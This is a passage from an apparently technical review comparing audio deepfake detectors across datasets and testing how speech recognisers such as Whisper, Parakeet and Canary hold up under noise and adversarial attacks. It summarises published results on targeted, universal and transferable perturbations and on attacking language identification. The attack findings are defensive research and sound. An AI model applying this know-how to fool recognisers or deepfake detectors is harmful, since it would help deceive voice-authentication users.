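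Lopez and colleagues found a larger increase in error from mixing datasets. A detector trained only on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 4.98% on the ASVspoof 5 test set. Adding the 2019 data and their own collection, which contains fakes from 28 vocoders, raised the EER to 10.17%, with the same noise and distortion added in training. Increasing the amount of ASVspoof 5 data in that mixture also raised the EER on In-the-Wild from 6.85% to 8.52%.

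Lopez and colleagues' best compromise left ASVspoof 5 out of the training set and instead used a detector trained on ASVspoof 5 as a teacher, whose outputs guided the new detector. This lowered the EER to 4.34% on the sample of ASVspoof 5 and 3.19% on In-the-Wild. They chose this configuration from nine by comparing results on the test sets, so it too might do worse on a dataset they hadn't used to choose it.

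The organisers' two experiments also show that the ASVspoof 5 ranking was a poor guide to performance on other collections. The single wav2vec 2.0 detector, trained on ASVspoof 5 alone, had about three times the EER of the four contest entries on ASVspoof 5. Yet it had a lower EER than any of the entries on all four other collections that appear in both experiments. On In-the-Wild, its EER was 2.50%, against 6.85% for the best entry. The samples differed in size, but that probably does not explain such wide gaps. The entrants had combined two to five models each and could check their results on part of the test set during the practice phase, so they may have fitted their systems to ASVspoof 5. In 2019, combining networks had similarly helped T28 on simulated replays and hurt it on real ones.

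### Newer generators

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (January 2026) combined the pre-trained model XLS-R with AASIST and trained the detector on Mandarin speech and clones from three free programs. Its EER was 0.83% on new speakers cloned with the same three programs and 24.84% on speech from eight newer synthesisers, most of them closed products or public demonstrations.

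The second test had only 157 genuine clips and 169 fakes, so the EER means about 39 genuine clips and 42 fakes were misclassified. With so few clips, the true rate could easily be seven points higher or lower, but would still be many times the first figure. The study does not separate the effect of the new synthesisers from the effect of the new genuine clips.

A change of language did less damage. The same detector had EERs of 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets from ASVspoof 2021, lower than any of the four leading ASVspoof 5 systems on their samples of the same data. Background noise 10 dB quieter than the speech raised its EER on familiar fakes from 0.83% to 16.24%, and adding distortion to the training recordings cut that to 2.55%. Developers can prepare for noise by producing it themselves, but they cannot produce fakes from synthesisers that do not exist yet.

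One way to imitate future fakes is to pass existing recordings through generative models and label the results fake. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, tried this with four kinds of model and a detector built on XLS-R and trained on the 2019 data.

| Added training data | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | CodecFake | Average over five collections |
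|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 17.9% | 36.8% | 15.8% |
| Rebuilt by HiFi-GAN, a vocoder | 0.2% | 23.8% | 39.6% | 20.9% |
| Rebuilt by DAC, a neural codec | 1.0% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt by Encodec, a neural codec | 0.3% | 23.0% | 29.8% | 14.2% |
| Rebuilt by a diffusion model | 0.2% | 18.2% | 27.1% | 12.2% |

Two of the four additions to the training data raised the average EER. Adding Encodec's output lowered the EER on Encodec fakes from 25% to 7%. Adding DAC's output lowered the EER on DAC fakes from 43% to 28%, but raised it on another codec's fakes from 29% to 69%. Paul and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with the 2015 attacks. Cheng and colleagues reduced the average to 8.2% with a better use of XLS-R's layers and a new training objective, but the EER on CodecFake was still 20.2%.

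Retraining a detector on a new attack can also weaken it against others. Nguyen, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?*, studied FOICE, software that estimates a person's voice from a photograph of their face. Four published detectors had EERs between 16% and 57% on FOICE speech. Retraining them on that speech cut the EER to below 0.5% for three detectors and to 15% for the fourth.

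They then tested the detectors on 1,400 fakes from SpeechT5, a synthesiser left out of the retraining. The accuracy of one detector, designed to find vocoder traces, fell from 38.7% to 3.9%, so it labelled nearly every fake as genuine. Another lost almost ten percentage points, and AASIST stayed about level. The only detector that improved was designed to separate the features that all fakes share from those of particular generators. The retraining data contained more genuine speech than fakes, which may have shifted the scores towards "genuine", so a new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy. These studies tested research detectors, and commercial products may perform differently.

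### Large speech recognisers under noise and under attack

Whisper is the obvious recogniser for testing the value of broad training. OpenAI trained its English-only versions on 438,000 hours of transcribed speech and its multilingual versions on those hours plus another 243,000. Whisper copes well with noise and unfamiliar recordings. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked Whisper with full access to the model and, for comparison, attacked a SpeechBrain recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech.

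The measure was word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, which can exceed 100%. The white noise was as loud as the speech, while the adversarial change, computed with projected gradient descent (PGD), was 35 dB quieter.

| Recogniser | Parameters | Ordinary speech | White noise | Adversarial change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% |
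| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% |

Whisper small handled white noise far better than the SpeechBrain model, but an untargeted attack damaged both about equally. Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's training gave no extra protection against such attacks. Size did help, since Whisper large made less than half as many errors under attack as Whisper tiny. Even so, an adversarial change 35 dB quieter than the speech harmed Whisper large more than noise as loud as the speech.

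Targeted attacks were harder. They made the SpeechBrain model output the attacker's sentence for all 17 recordings, Whisper small for 9 and Whisper large for 14. The attack on Whisper large also needed a louder change, on average about 27 dB below the speech instead of 37 dB. Olivier and Raj say they required at least 30 dB for a success, so the counts for the largest models are uncertain.

Training on many languages also created a new way to attack speech recognisers. Multilingual Whisper first identifies the spoken language, and an attacker can target that step alone. With a change 45 dB quieter than the speech, Olivier and Raj made Whisper medium misidentify the language, which raised its word error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, two languages with little training data. A single change, computed in advance for all recordings, raised the error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points.

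Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a larger comparison, *Speech Robust Bench*, which tested recognisers on 114 kinds of difficult audio, including noise, echo, accents, special effects and adversarial changes. In the table, the distortion score is the average rise in word error rate across the non-adversarial conditions, adjusted for how badly each one degrades the sound. The last two columns give the unadjusted rise in percentage points.

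| Recogniser | Distortion score | Change computed for each recording | One change for all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet RNN-T, 1.1 billion parameters | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Canary, 1 billion parameters | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| HuBERT XL | 33.5 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| Whisper base | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

The wav2vec 2.0 model had the worst distortion score and was the hardest to attack with a change tailored to each recording. Parakeet and Canary performed well under distortion but were among the easiest to attack. When the attacker had to use one change for all recordings, Whisper base did best and wav2vec 2.0 large did worst.

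Across all the models, Shah and colleagues found that larger ones tended to resist both kinds of disturbance better, while the number of hours of training data made little difference. Part of this pattern may come from how the models produce text, since recognisers that label each frame separately, such as wav2vec 2.0, resisted attacks better than those that write the transcript one piece at a time. The attacks were standard ones, not adapted to each model, so the differences between models may also reflect how well PGD suits them.

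Newer versions handle noise better still. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports that the new Parakeet got 2.15% of words wrong when the speech was 10 dB louder than the noise, and 12.21% when the noise was 5 dB louder than the speech. The new Canary got 2.29% and 19.38% wrong in the same conditions. Given how the earlier Parakeet and Canary models fared under attack, these results are no reason to expect the new models to resist adversarial changes.

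### Attacks that carry over between pre-trained models

Pre-training may even make some attacks easier. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) showed that targeted adversarial examples transfer between speech recognisers built on models such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Two years earlier, Abdullah's team had found almost no transfer between recognisers. By removing one component at a time, the 2022 study identified self-supervised pre-training, which needs no labels, as the main cause of the transfer.

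*Beyond Waveform Robustness* has since extended the finding to Whisper. Its attack on speech features used only Whisper small to compute the changes. The altered recordings gave Whisper large a word error rate of 52.96%, and they remained effective when the model was adversarially trained or had AudioPure in front of it. They also worked against recognisers built on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

Countermeasures may have the same weakness. All five leading teams in the open condition of ASVspoof 5 built on wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, which anyone can download, so an attacker without the finished detector can still get most of its network. The Malafide filters tuned on other detectors did little harm to the wav2vec 2.0 detector, but none of those other detectors used a foundation model. Tuning a filter on one wav2vec 2.0 detector and trying it on another would be a better test.

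### One remedy for two problems

Broad pre-training has helped countermeasures detect unseen fakes much more than it has helped recognisers resist attacks. Every team known to have added it in the open condition of ASVspoof 5 cut its EER by more than half, although EERs are still several times higher on new collections. In speech recognition, larger models resist adversarial changes somewhat better, but more hours of speech bring little benefit, and gains in robustness to noise do not carry over to attacks. This favours the view that the two kinds of failure have different causes. Training on many kinds of speech covers more of what new recordings will sound like, but an attacker searches for inputs unlike any ordinary recording.

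Noise robustness can still help a defence indirectly. Olivier and Raj added random noise to every recording before a small Whisper model transcribed it, which works only if the model tolerates noise. The word error rate fell from 90.3% to 35.6% under attack but rose from 3.4% to 9.6% on ordinary speech. Olivier and Raj do not describe averaging the attack over the random noise, the step that let Chen and colleagues defeat a similar defence for speaker recognition, so the protection may be smaller than it looks.

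In both fields, a good rank on one benchmark carried over poorly to others. Canary ranked first on a public speech recognition leaderboard but fifth for robustness to distortion on Speech Robust Bench, while Whisper large ranked tenth on the leaderboard and first on the benchmark. Shah and colleagues found that recognisers with fewer errors on clean speech tended to be more robust, but the relation was much weaker for adversarial changes than for other distortions. Nobody has yet ranked the open-condition countermeasures by how well they withstand an attacker who has a copy of them.
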